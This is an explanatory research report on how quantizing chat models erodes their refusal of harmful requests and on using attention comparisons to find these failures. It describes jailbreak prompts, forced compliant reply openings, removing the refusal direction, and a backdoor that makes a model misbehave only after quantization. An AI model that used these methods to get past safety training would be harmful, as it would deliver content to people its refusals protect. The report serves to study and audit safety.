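# Using attention weights to find safety failures caused by quantization in language models

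## Background: attention, refusal and quantization

Quantization stores a neural network's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8, 4 or 3 instead of 16. People quantize large language models to make them smaller. An 8-billion-parameter chat model takes up about 15 GiB at 16 bits, and Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, cut one to less than a quarter of that size with a 3-bit format. The smaller copy answers most questions much as the original did. But developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a quantized copy sometimes answers a request that the original refused, even when the usual quality scores hardly change.

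One way to look for such failures is to compare attention in the original model and its quantized copy. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the model's next step. If the original gives a large share of its attention to the harmful word in a request and the copy gives that word less, the difference might explain why the copy no longer refuses, and might help identify other requests at risk. Researchers have tested most parts of this comparison separately, but nobody seems to have published the whole of it on harmful prompts, from attention through to lost refusals.

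### From prompt to reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the user's message into tokens and wraps them in a chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. The markers after the user's message, called post-instruction tokens, are the same for every request. The model processes them just before it generates its reply, so it must be able to use what it has computed about the request from those positions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state".

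From that position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the reply so far. An early token therefore affects the probabilities of all later ones. For example, a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

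Every token position in the model carries a vector, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which both read from the stream and add their results back to it. Only the attention step moves information between positions, because the feed-forward step processes each position separately.

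### The attention formula

An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel; the original design by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, had eight per layer. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a position offers to be matched against, and the value for the content the head will copy if the match is good. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

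softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns one position's scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Suppose that, for the harmless request "How do I kill a Python process?", one head at the last template token gives "kill" a score of 2, "process" a score of 1 and two other tokens a score of 0. Ignoring the remaining tokens, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The head sums the four value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the template token's residual stream.

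The example also shows why refusal needs attention. "Kill" is alarming on its own and "process" makes it harmless, but "process" comes later. These models mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their share of attention zero. The position of "kill" therefore can't receive information from "process", so the model has to combine the two words at a later position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable things. Its attention weights determine where it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Their analysis used toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward steps, but the algebra of a single head is the same in a large model. Comparing attention weights between two models is therefore limited, because two heads with identical attention weights can still copy different content.

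### Two meanings of "attention weights"

In the literature, "attention weights" can mean either the softmax shares, such as the 0.61 above, or the learned matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning. It reports that quantization distorts attention weights, based on a comparison of stored matrices that involved running no prompts. It also reports that the query and key matrices are more sensitive than the value and output matrices. Because queries and keys determine the shares, this suggests that quantization may also change the shares, but the comparison did not measure them.

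In this report, an attention weight is the share of attention that a head gives to one position when processing another. The learned matrices in an attention layer are called projection matrices. These are the same for every prompt, while an attention weight is computed for a particular prompt, head and pair of positions. The full table of attention weights for one head on one input is that head's attention pattern. Weight quantization changes the projection matrices directly, and this changes the attention weights by an amount that depends on the prompt.

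### Refusal as trained behaviour

The first and longest phase of a model's training teaches it to predict text and does not aim at refusal, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) names the two usual methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. Both push the model towards replies that people preferred in comparisons. This training changes the same parameters that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, and a quantizer has no labels to identify which ones refusal needs.

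Refusal does leave a recognisable trace in the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced what people now call the refusal direction. The recipe is to run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the residual-stream vectors of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtract:

r = mean(x over harmful prompts) − mean(x over harmless prompts)

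Each combination of layer and post-instruction position gives one candidate direction r. To choose among the candidates, researchers run two tests on held-out prompts. In the first, they remove the component along r from every vector x, x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and check whether the model stops refusing harmful requests. In the second, they add r, x′ = x + r, and check whether the model starts refusing harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that passed both tests in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

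Joad and colleagues later computed directions for eleven categories of refusal, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet steering the model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, so the directions were nearly interchangeable for increasing refusals. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but a third to a half of the refusals in categories unrelated to safety remained.

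*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's own token and a separate refusal direction at the post-instruction token. A model could answer a successful jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around refusal training, while still representing the request as harmful. If harmfulness registers at one position and refusal forms at another, attention heads must carry the signal between them, because no other part of a transformer moves information between positions. This is probably the best theoretical reason to look at attention when a quantized copy stops refusing, though it does not show that the failure occurs in this transfer.

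Quantization does not always destroy the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the procedure on quantized copies of two Llama chat models, using 128 prompts of each kind to compute the candidate directions and 32 to choose among them. A single direction still controlled refusal, and it came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. They give the compression rate as 50%, so the result provides little evidence about 3-bit copies.

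### What rounding does to a weight

The simplest quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it as

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits and Δ, the scale, is the gap between neighbouring grid points. The file holds the small integers and the scale, and the software multiplies them back together when the model runs. Here are four weights at 4 bits. The largest has size 0.80, so the scale is 0.80/8 = 0.10.

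| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The smallest weight has been rounded to zero. At 3 bits the scale doubles to 0.20, and the two middle weights become −0.40 and 0.20, with errors of −0.08 and +0.07. As a rule of thumb, Kurt models the error as uniformly distributed between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, where Δ is the step size. Its variance is then Δ²/12, and each extra bit cuts that to about a quarter.

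One large weight sets the scale for all the weights that share it. Without the −0.80, the scale for the other three would be 0.32/8 = 0.04, two of them would be recovered exactly, and the third would be off by only 0.01. Quantizers therefore split a matrix into groups, commonly of 32 or 128 weights, and give each group its own scale. Smaller groups reduce the error but require more scales to be stored. A 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in groups of 32 and an eighth of a bit in groups of 128.

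How much an error matters also depends on the input that the weight multiplies. If the input is 10, an error of only 0.04 in the weight changes the output by 0.4. The better quantization methods are based on this fact.

- **Round-to-nearest** ignores it. It applies the formula above and stops.
- **GPTQ**, by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), rounds a matrix column by column. After each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on sample inputs stays as close as possible to the original output.
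- **AWQ** finds the roughly 1% of weight channels that receive the largest inputs, scales their weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to match. Doubling the 0.04 above gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.10; with the input halved to 5 the output is 0.5 against a true 0.4, an error of 0.1 where plain rounding gave 0.4.
- **GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its older formats, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, use blocks of 32 weights with one scale each, and Q4_1 adds an offset. The newer "K" formats, such as Q4_K_M, nest small groups inside blocks of 256 and often quantize the scales too.

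Each quantized copy of a model, or build, thus has its own pattern of errors, and two "4-bit" builds of the same model can differ. GPTQ and AWQ also depend on a calibration set, the sample text that supplies their inputs. Lin and colleagues drew theirs from pre-training data to avoid fitting the method to any one task. Refused requests are presumably rare in such text, and if so, neither method specifically protects the inputs that matter for refusal.

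### Weights and the KV cache

Everything so far concerns weight quantization. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, every format the program offers for model files uses this kind of quantization. The file stores low-bit parameters, and the software restores them for the computation. Quantization can also be applied to the KV cache, which keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that the software doesn't have to recompute them at each step of text generation. In long conversations this cache outgrows everything else in memory, and operators shrink it by storing the keys and values at low precision.

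Rounding uses the same arithmetic for weights and the cache. Weights are rounded once, before any prompt, so the same errors recur in every conversation. The cache is rounded while the model runs, so its errors depend on the prompt. Xu and colleagues, who left all weights at 16 bits, describe setting one scale per layer, per token, per channel (a single dimension of the key or value vectors), or per group of channels, often 64. A few channels have far wider ranges than the rest, and under a shared scale they make the rounding coarser for the others, as the −0.80 did in the table.

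Cache quantization rounds the stored keys and values. A rounded key changes the attention scores and therefore the attention weights, while a rounded value changes what the head copies but not that head's attention weights. Queries in the first layer stay exact, but those in later layers change because they are computed from a residual stream altered by earlier errors. Weight quantization changes queries, keys and values from the first layer on if it covers all the projection matrices.

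### Perplexity and blind spots

The standard check on a new build is perplexity. One runs the model over a fixed text, often Wikipedia articles, records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(next token))

A perplexity of 7 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better. For OPT-6.7B, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.86 for the original model, 23.54 after 3-bit round-to-nearest quantization and 11.39 after 3-bit AWQ. By this measure, AWQ avoided nearly all the damage caused by round-to-nearest.

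An average can hide uneven losses, even among ordinary skills. In Kurt's smallest 3-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 7.32 to 8.96. The model's score on a common-sense test fell only from 72.5 to 71.9, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3.

Changes in refusal are even harder to detect with perplexity. A blind spot is a kind of request that the original model refuses and the quantized copy answers, without the usual quality tests detecting the change. Each refusal that turns into compliance is a flip. Encyclopedia text contains no requests to refuse, so perplexity on that text doesn't measure refusal. Adding a few refusals would barely help. Suppose a 1,000-token test text included one refusal, and quantization made its first token a thousand times less likely. The average log-probability would drop by about 0.007 and perplexity would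 rise from 7.32 to 7.37, well within what people accept from a good 4-bit build. Xu and colleagues write that refusal is "a behavior, not a likelihood". In one of their cases, a model lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose by 3%.

Counting refusals is better, but the total can also mislead. Rababah and colleagues show this for accuracy. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, both may be correct on as few as 20% of all the questions. The same is true of refusals. If the original model and its quantized build each refuse 60 of 100 test prompts, as many as 40 of the original's refusals could have flipped to answers, offset by 40 new refusals on other prompts. Finding flips requires comparing the two models prompt by prompt, with exactly the same tokens given to both.

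## How quantization changes what a model refuses

Comparing models prompt by prompt is difficult because the label on a reply can change from refusal to compliance when hardly anything about the model has changed. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how often this happens before testing 4-bit builds.

The study used three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so removes chance. For the first two models, Kaya generated 100 replies to harmful requests twice from the same 16-bit weights and got identical text. Kaya then used an 8-bit build of each model as a null, a comparison that should show no effect. The 8-bit builds assigned ordinary replies almost exactly the same probability as the originals did. But only 8%, 35% and 7% of their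 replies to harmful requests, respectively, matched the original's token for token, and the language model judging the replies gave a different label for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests.

These changes cancelled out. The rate of harmful replies moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and none of the three differed significantly from zero. In this test the software had already written the first few words of a compliant reply, which left many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Near that boundary, a tiny perturbation can alter an early token, which can change the reply's label in either direction.

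Random sampling can also change whether a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For 18–28% of prompts, a model refused in some runs and complied in others. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example of a refusal that disappeared when only the temperature changed. When Kaya sampled replies, two runs of the same original model differed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The rates were only slightly higher between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build, at 18.1% and 19.4%.

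One flip is therefore weak evidence that quantization did anything. Someone who collects flipped prompts and searches the attention weights for a cause will include many that an 8-bit build might have flipped too. Kaya separates the shift, which is the difference between the two models' rates of harmful replies on the same prompts, from the churn, which is the share of prompts whose label differs. The significance test uses only the prompts whose labels differ and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than chance would explain.

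### Opposite shifts at 4 bits

The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Its default is round-to-nearest quantization in groups of 64 weights. Kaya compared each build with its original in two settings and specified the main tests before collecting the data for them.

In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue a compliant reply whose first eight tokens were already written. Those tokens came from a copy of the original model with its refusal direction removed, so every build of a model continued the same words. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so forcing them should make any erosion of refusal easy to detect. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own opening. These prompts were separate from the 200 Kaya had used to explore the effect.

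| 4-bit shift in compliance, percentage points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. Under a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with the label moving towards harm on 68 requests and away from it on 33. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, with 54 prompts going from compliance to refusal and 13 going the other way.

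Human labels gave a much larger shift for Qwen2.5-3B, +19.4 points instead of the judge model's +6.2. The gap mostly comes from replies cut off at the 128-token limit, which 85% of this build's replies reached. Many of them opened with something like a refusal, then began to comply before the cutoff. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content was already in the text, while the human annotator also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it. The human estimate has a 95% interval from +6.0 to +33.4, so the direction of the shift looks solid but its size is uncertain. Kaya was the only annotator and labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge found a difference, but only 50 of the other 461.

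Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it refused more without getting better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance. The model refused plain safe requests about as often as before. The change seems to lie in how the model opens its reply, because the shift shrank to −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, when the software forced the words "Sure, here is" on the same jailbreak prompts. This suggests looking for a cause in this model at the last template tokens, where it computes its first word. Qwen2.5-3B's shift appears after the opening, so an attention comparison for that model would also need to cover the first tokens of the reply.

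A general loss of ability doesn't account for the shifts. Kaya measured how much less probability each quantized build gave to the original model's harmless replies. Of the three models at 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least probability but had the largest shift. MXFP4, a different 4-bit format, caused the largest loss in every model, yet its forced-start shift for Qwen2.5-3B was −0.7 points.

### Rounding error against other errors of the same size

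A 4-bit build is the original model with a small error in nearly every weight. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build may refuse more because any errors of that size would have this effect, or because of the particular errors that rounding produced. Kaya tested this by building models with fake rounding errors.

For each matrix W that the 4-bit build quantizes, the rounding error E is the restored 4-bit weights minus W. This method adds an altered version of E to W and runs the result at 16 bits. The four weights from the earlier rounding example (−0.80, −0.32, 0.13 and 0.04) show what each alteration does.

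| Build | Error added | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, W + E | 0, +0.02, −0.03, −0.04 | −0.80, −0.30, 0.10, 0 |
| Mirror, W − E | 0, −0.02, +0.03, +0.04 | −0.80, −0.34, 0.16, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | −0.03, 0, −0.04, +0.02 | −0.83, −0.32, 0.09, 0.06 |
| Gaussian | +0.010, +0.050, −0.010, +0.014 | −0.790, −0.270, 0.120, 0.054 |
| Half size, W + ½E | 0, +0.01, −0.015, −0.02 | −0.80, −0.31, 0.115, 0.02 |
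| Double size, W + 2E | 0, +0.04, −0.06, −0.08 | −0.80, −0.28, 0.07, −0.04 |

Shuffling moves the same error values to different weights within each group of 64. The Gaussian builds replace the real values with random noise, scaled so that the errors in each row of the matrix have the same root-sum-square as under rounding. Kaya made three builds of each kind. The first row of the table is a check that W + E at 16 bits behaves like the real 4-bit build, as it should. It did, with shifts of +4.8 and −10.7 points.

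These are the shifts in compliance, in percentage points, for the two models that had one:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

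The six random builds average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, although neither mirror build on its own differed significantly from the original. Halving or doubling the error changed the shift nearly in proportion. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just the error's size.

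The half-size build of Llama-3.2-3B matters most for anyone who relies on perplexity, because it was 5.8 points less compliant than the original while its average log-probability on the original's harmless replies fell by only 0.005 per token. A loss of that size would raise a perplexity of 7.32 to 7.36, which few people would notice.

The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. All six random builds of Qwen2.5-3B stayed within 3 points of zero, well short of the real shift. Llama-3.2-3B's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift. Its MXFP4 build cut compliance by 16.0 points, even though that format's error is almost unrelated to the default's (the typical cosine similarity is 0.07). So part of Llama-3.2-3B's shift, up to a third by Kaya's estimate, may be a general response to perturbation.

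The near-proportional response is also not very surprising. By basic calculus, scaling any small change to a model's weights should scale its effect roughly in proportion, and reversing the change should reverse the effect. The scaled builds show that this error pushes refusal in a consistent direction, but not that rounding errors differ in kind from other errors.

Builds from other quantizers had different effects at about the same bit width. An AWQ build moved Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points but Llama-3.2-3B by only +1.0. A GPTQ build moved Llama-3.2-3B by −5.2. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M shifted neither model, even though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. Its larger size doesn't explain this, because an mlx-lm build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1.

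### The refusal direction moved in unaffected builds too

Kaya also measured how far each build's residual stream, just before the next token, pointed along the original model's refusal direction. If lost refusals come from a weaker refusal signal, this projection should be lower in builds that comply more.

Across 15 builds, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 and not significant. Two results under a forced start were consistent with a link between lower projection and greater compliance. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had a lower projection than its original (−0.80), and the mirror build had a slightly higher one (+0.13). But a Gaussian build and the MXFP4 build lowered the projection nearly as much as the 4-bit build did (−0.66 and −0.61) without making the model more compliant. The 4-bit build also lowered it further under a free start (−1.42), where behaviour didn't shift.

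The prediction fit Llama-3.2-3B a little better, with a correlation of −0.54 across 14 builds. But in the double-size build, whose behaviour changed most, the projection moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

An attention comparison could fail in the same way. If the 4-bit build gives less attention to a harmful word and also refuses less, the two changes may look connected even if they aren't. One check is to measure the same attention weights in builds that have an equally large error but refuse as often as the original model, such as Kaya's shuffled and Gaussian builds.

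### What other audits found

Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers evaluate a model at full precision, assume the result holds for the compressed version and rarely check it again. The most alarming of the existing audits, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

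Kadadekar looked for "hidden danger" builds, whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while their quality score, which measures how closely replies resemble reference answers, stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. In the worst case, a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. The llama.cpp formats did far better. By the judge model's labels, no Q4_K_M build's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after other checks.

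As in Kaya's study, internal measurements were little help in identifying the dangerous builds. In every AWQ and GPTQ build that Kadadekar probed, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, including builds that had lost most of their refusals. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was true of the AWQ and GPTQ builds generally, so it didn't distinguish the dangerous ones. The wording of refusals was a better clue, because builds that lost many refusals also began their replies in more varied ways.

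Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much less alarming conclusion. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures, and collected about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mattered more for stability. At the highest setting, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53%, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and high temperature together generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

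Two further audits, as Kaya summarises them, fall in between. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods...*, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently the safest. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) wrote compliant openings into the assistant's turn of GGUF builds, much like a forced start. At 2 bits, the failures were concentrated in the smallest models. Xu and colleagues found that refusals can also disappear when only the KV cache is quantized. An attacker can also make rounding error harmful by training a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

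### Why the audits disagree

Two of these studies tested Llama-3.2-3B and got conflicting results. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal fell by 22.7 points in the AWQ build and 20.9 points in the GPTQ build. In Kaya's study, the AWQ build barely changed and the GPTQ build became less compliant. The prompts may explain the difference, since Kadadekar measured refusal of plain harmful requests while Kaya used jailbreak prompts. The two AWQ files may also contain different quantization errors. Running both prompt sets on both pairs of files would show which difference matters.

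Whether an audit finds no effect from quantization or a large one can depend on the prompts alone. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift under a forced start but a 10-point shift on jailbreak prompts.

Results also vary with the scoring method. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar found a 65-point gap between the refusal rates from text matching and from a judge model. Switching to a stronger judge made much less difference. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of items, and none of the builds' classifications changed. Some audits also combine refusal with other tasks. For example, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes a multiple-choice safety test in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest likelihood. A model could do well on that test and still answer harmful requests.

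Many audits are also too small for the effects they look for. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative bound on the smallest shift that a paired comparison can reliably detect:

δ ≤ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) · √(ρ/m)

m is the number of prompts, and ρ is the share on which the two models disagree. The z values come from the normal distribution and depend on α, the accepted risk of a false alarm, and β, the accepted risk of missing a real shift. At the usual 5% and 20%, they add up to 2.80. For Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, ρ was 18%, so 562 prompts can detect a shift of about 5 points, while 100 prompts can detect only one of about 12. A 100-prompt audit would usually miss the 6-point shift that Kaya found, and if it did find a significant result, chance would probably have exaggerated it. Early results can also shrink on new prompts. Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied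 10.0 points more often on the 200 exploratory prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new ones.

Kaya's controls suggest that some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurement, because two builds of one model can have errors that push refusal in different directions. Studies of random noise fit this explanation only loosely. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that light noise in the weights or activations can substantially weaken a model's safety training, whereas Kaya's six random builds had almost no effect on average. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Liu and colleagues didn't match their noise to any quantizer's error.

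### Requests near the boundary

Audits report overall rates, but finding a blind spot requires knowing which requests will flip from refusal to compliance. One useful measure is the margin by which the model favours refusing over complying. At the first token of a reply, one can compute it as the score of the most likely refusing word minus the score of the most likely complying word. The model starts to refuse when the margin is positive, so a flip at that token means the margin has dropped below zero.

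Suppose quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every margin. The decision on a request with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 31% for a margin of half σ and 2% for a margin of twice σ. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this noise model on quantized reward models, which score replies rather than write them. It estimates σ from half of a set of comparisons and finds that the share of comparisons with a margin below 2σ predicted the rate of changed decisions in the other half.

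Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) describe the effect differently in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, their study of sixteen models found that quantization shrinks margins rather than simply adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. Shrinkage alone can't flip a refusal, because half of a positive margin is still positive, but it leaves the request closer to the boundary, so a smaller additional change can flip the decision.

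Both accounts predict that weakly held refusals break first, and the evidence supports this. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined two models that choose between fixed answers. In one, the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the decisions that changed in the Q4_K_M build, though that build also changed a decision the original had made with 94% confidence. For refusals, Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam (2026), *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. The refusals that the original held most weakly were the ones that broke under real 4-bit error, and a model based on random weight noise predicted too few flips.

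The margin is a useful baseline for an attention comparison because measuring it takes one run of the original model and no quantized copy. If a change in attention to the harmful word only identifies requests that were already close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, it adds nothing to a prediction based on the original model alone.

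## Choosing the tokens and extracting the attention weights

Each attention weight belongs to a pair of positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. Comparing a model with its quantized copy therefore requires choosing both which tokens ought to receive attention and which positions ought to give it. A 200-token prompt has 20,100 such pairs in each head, and an 8-billion-parameter model typically has about a thousand heads. Among these 20 million weights, some will always differ between the two models in a way that looks meaningful, so it is safer to choose the positions using the original model alone, before looking at the copy.

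### Four groups of tokens

The natural choice is to measure attention to the words that make a request harmful. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, give an example from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts pictures as well as text. When a typed request mentioned a bomb, the model attended strongly to the word "bomb" and refused. When a picture showed the bomb instead, it attended only weakly to that part of the picture and answered. *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes a similar loss of attention to the unsafe part of a request across several kinds of text jailbreak. Both studies varied the prompt and kept the model's weights fixed, so neither is evidence about quantization.

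A model may represent a request's harmfulness at a different token from the harmful word. The separate harmfulness and refusal directions mentioned earlier come from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. At each position, they grouped the harmful requests that the model had refused into one cluster and the harmless requests that it had accepted into another. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted tended to lie nearer the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but nearer the harmless cluster at the last template token.

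They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

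If harmful test prompts tend to end in different tokens from harmless ones, a difference between them at the last instruction token may have nothing to do with harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction in the same way for 75 training runs. In 71 of them, how far a prompt lay along that direction depended on which token ended the instruction.

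The instructions in the system prompt are a second group of tokens to measure attention to. A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation, and if it contains the rule against some kind of request, attention has to carry that rule to the reply. Such instructions can have a large effect. Park and colleagues tested a defence that adds a safety instruction to the user's query, and it raised the rate at which LLaVA-1.5-7B refused harmless requests from 4% to 46% on one benchmark. But many refusals come from training and need no instruction. Deleting the system prompt and rerunning the original model shows which refusals depend on it, and attention to the system prompt is worth measuring mainly for those refusals.

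Template tokens matter mostly as query positions, where the model gathers information from earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues observed that a model may stop refusing a request when the marker that closes the instruction is missing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of replies. The residual stream separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly at these inserted tokens than at the last generated token, and inserting a plain newline worked far less well. Inserting the assistant header after a partly written reply, in both the original and the quantized model, could give a comparable query position at any depth in the reply.

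The fourth group is the first few tokens of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base versions of these models, which have had no safety training, also usually continued a refusal if the researchers wrote its opening. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model.

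Safety training seems to exploit this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat and base models on the same harmful answers and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Forcing the chat models to start their replies with progressively longer openings from a harmful answer raised their rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

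How far "the first few tokens" extends depends on the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training method that suppresses unsafe text well into the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, its suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, against 3.3 for standard direct preference optimization. For the quantized models discussed so far, a short window looks adequate. Kaya also varied the number of forced tokens. With none, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies 2.7 points more often than the original. With two, the gap was 6.8 points, about the same as with eight.

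### Marking the tokens

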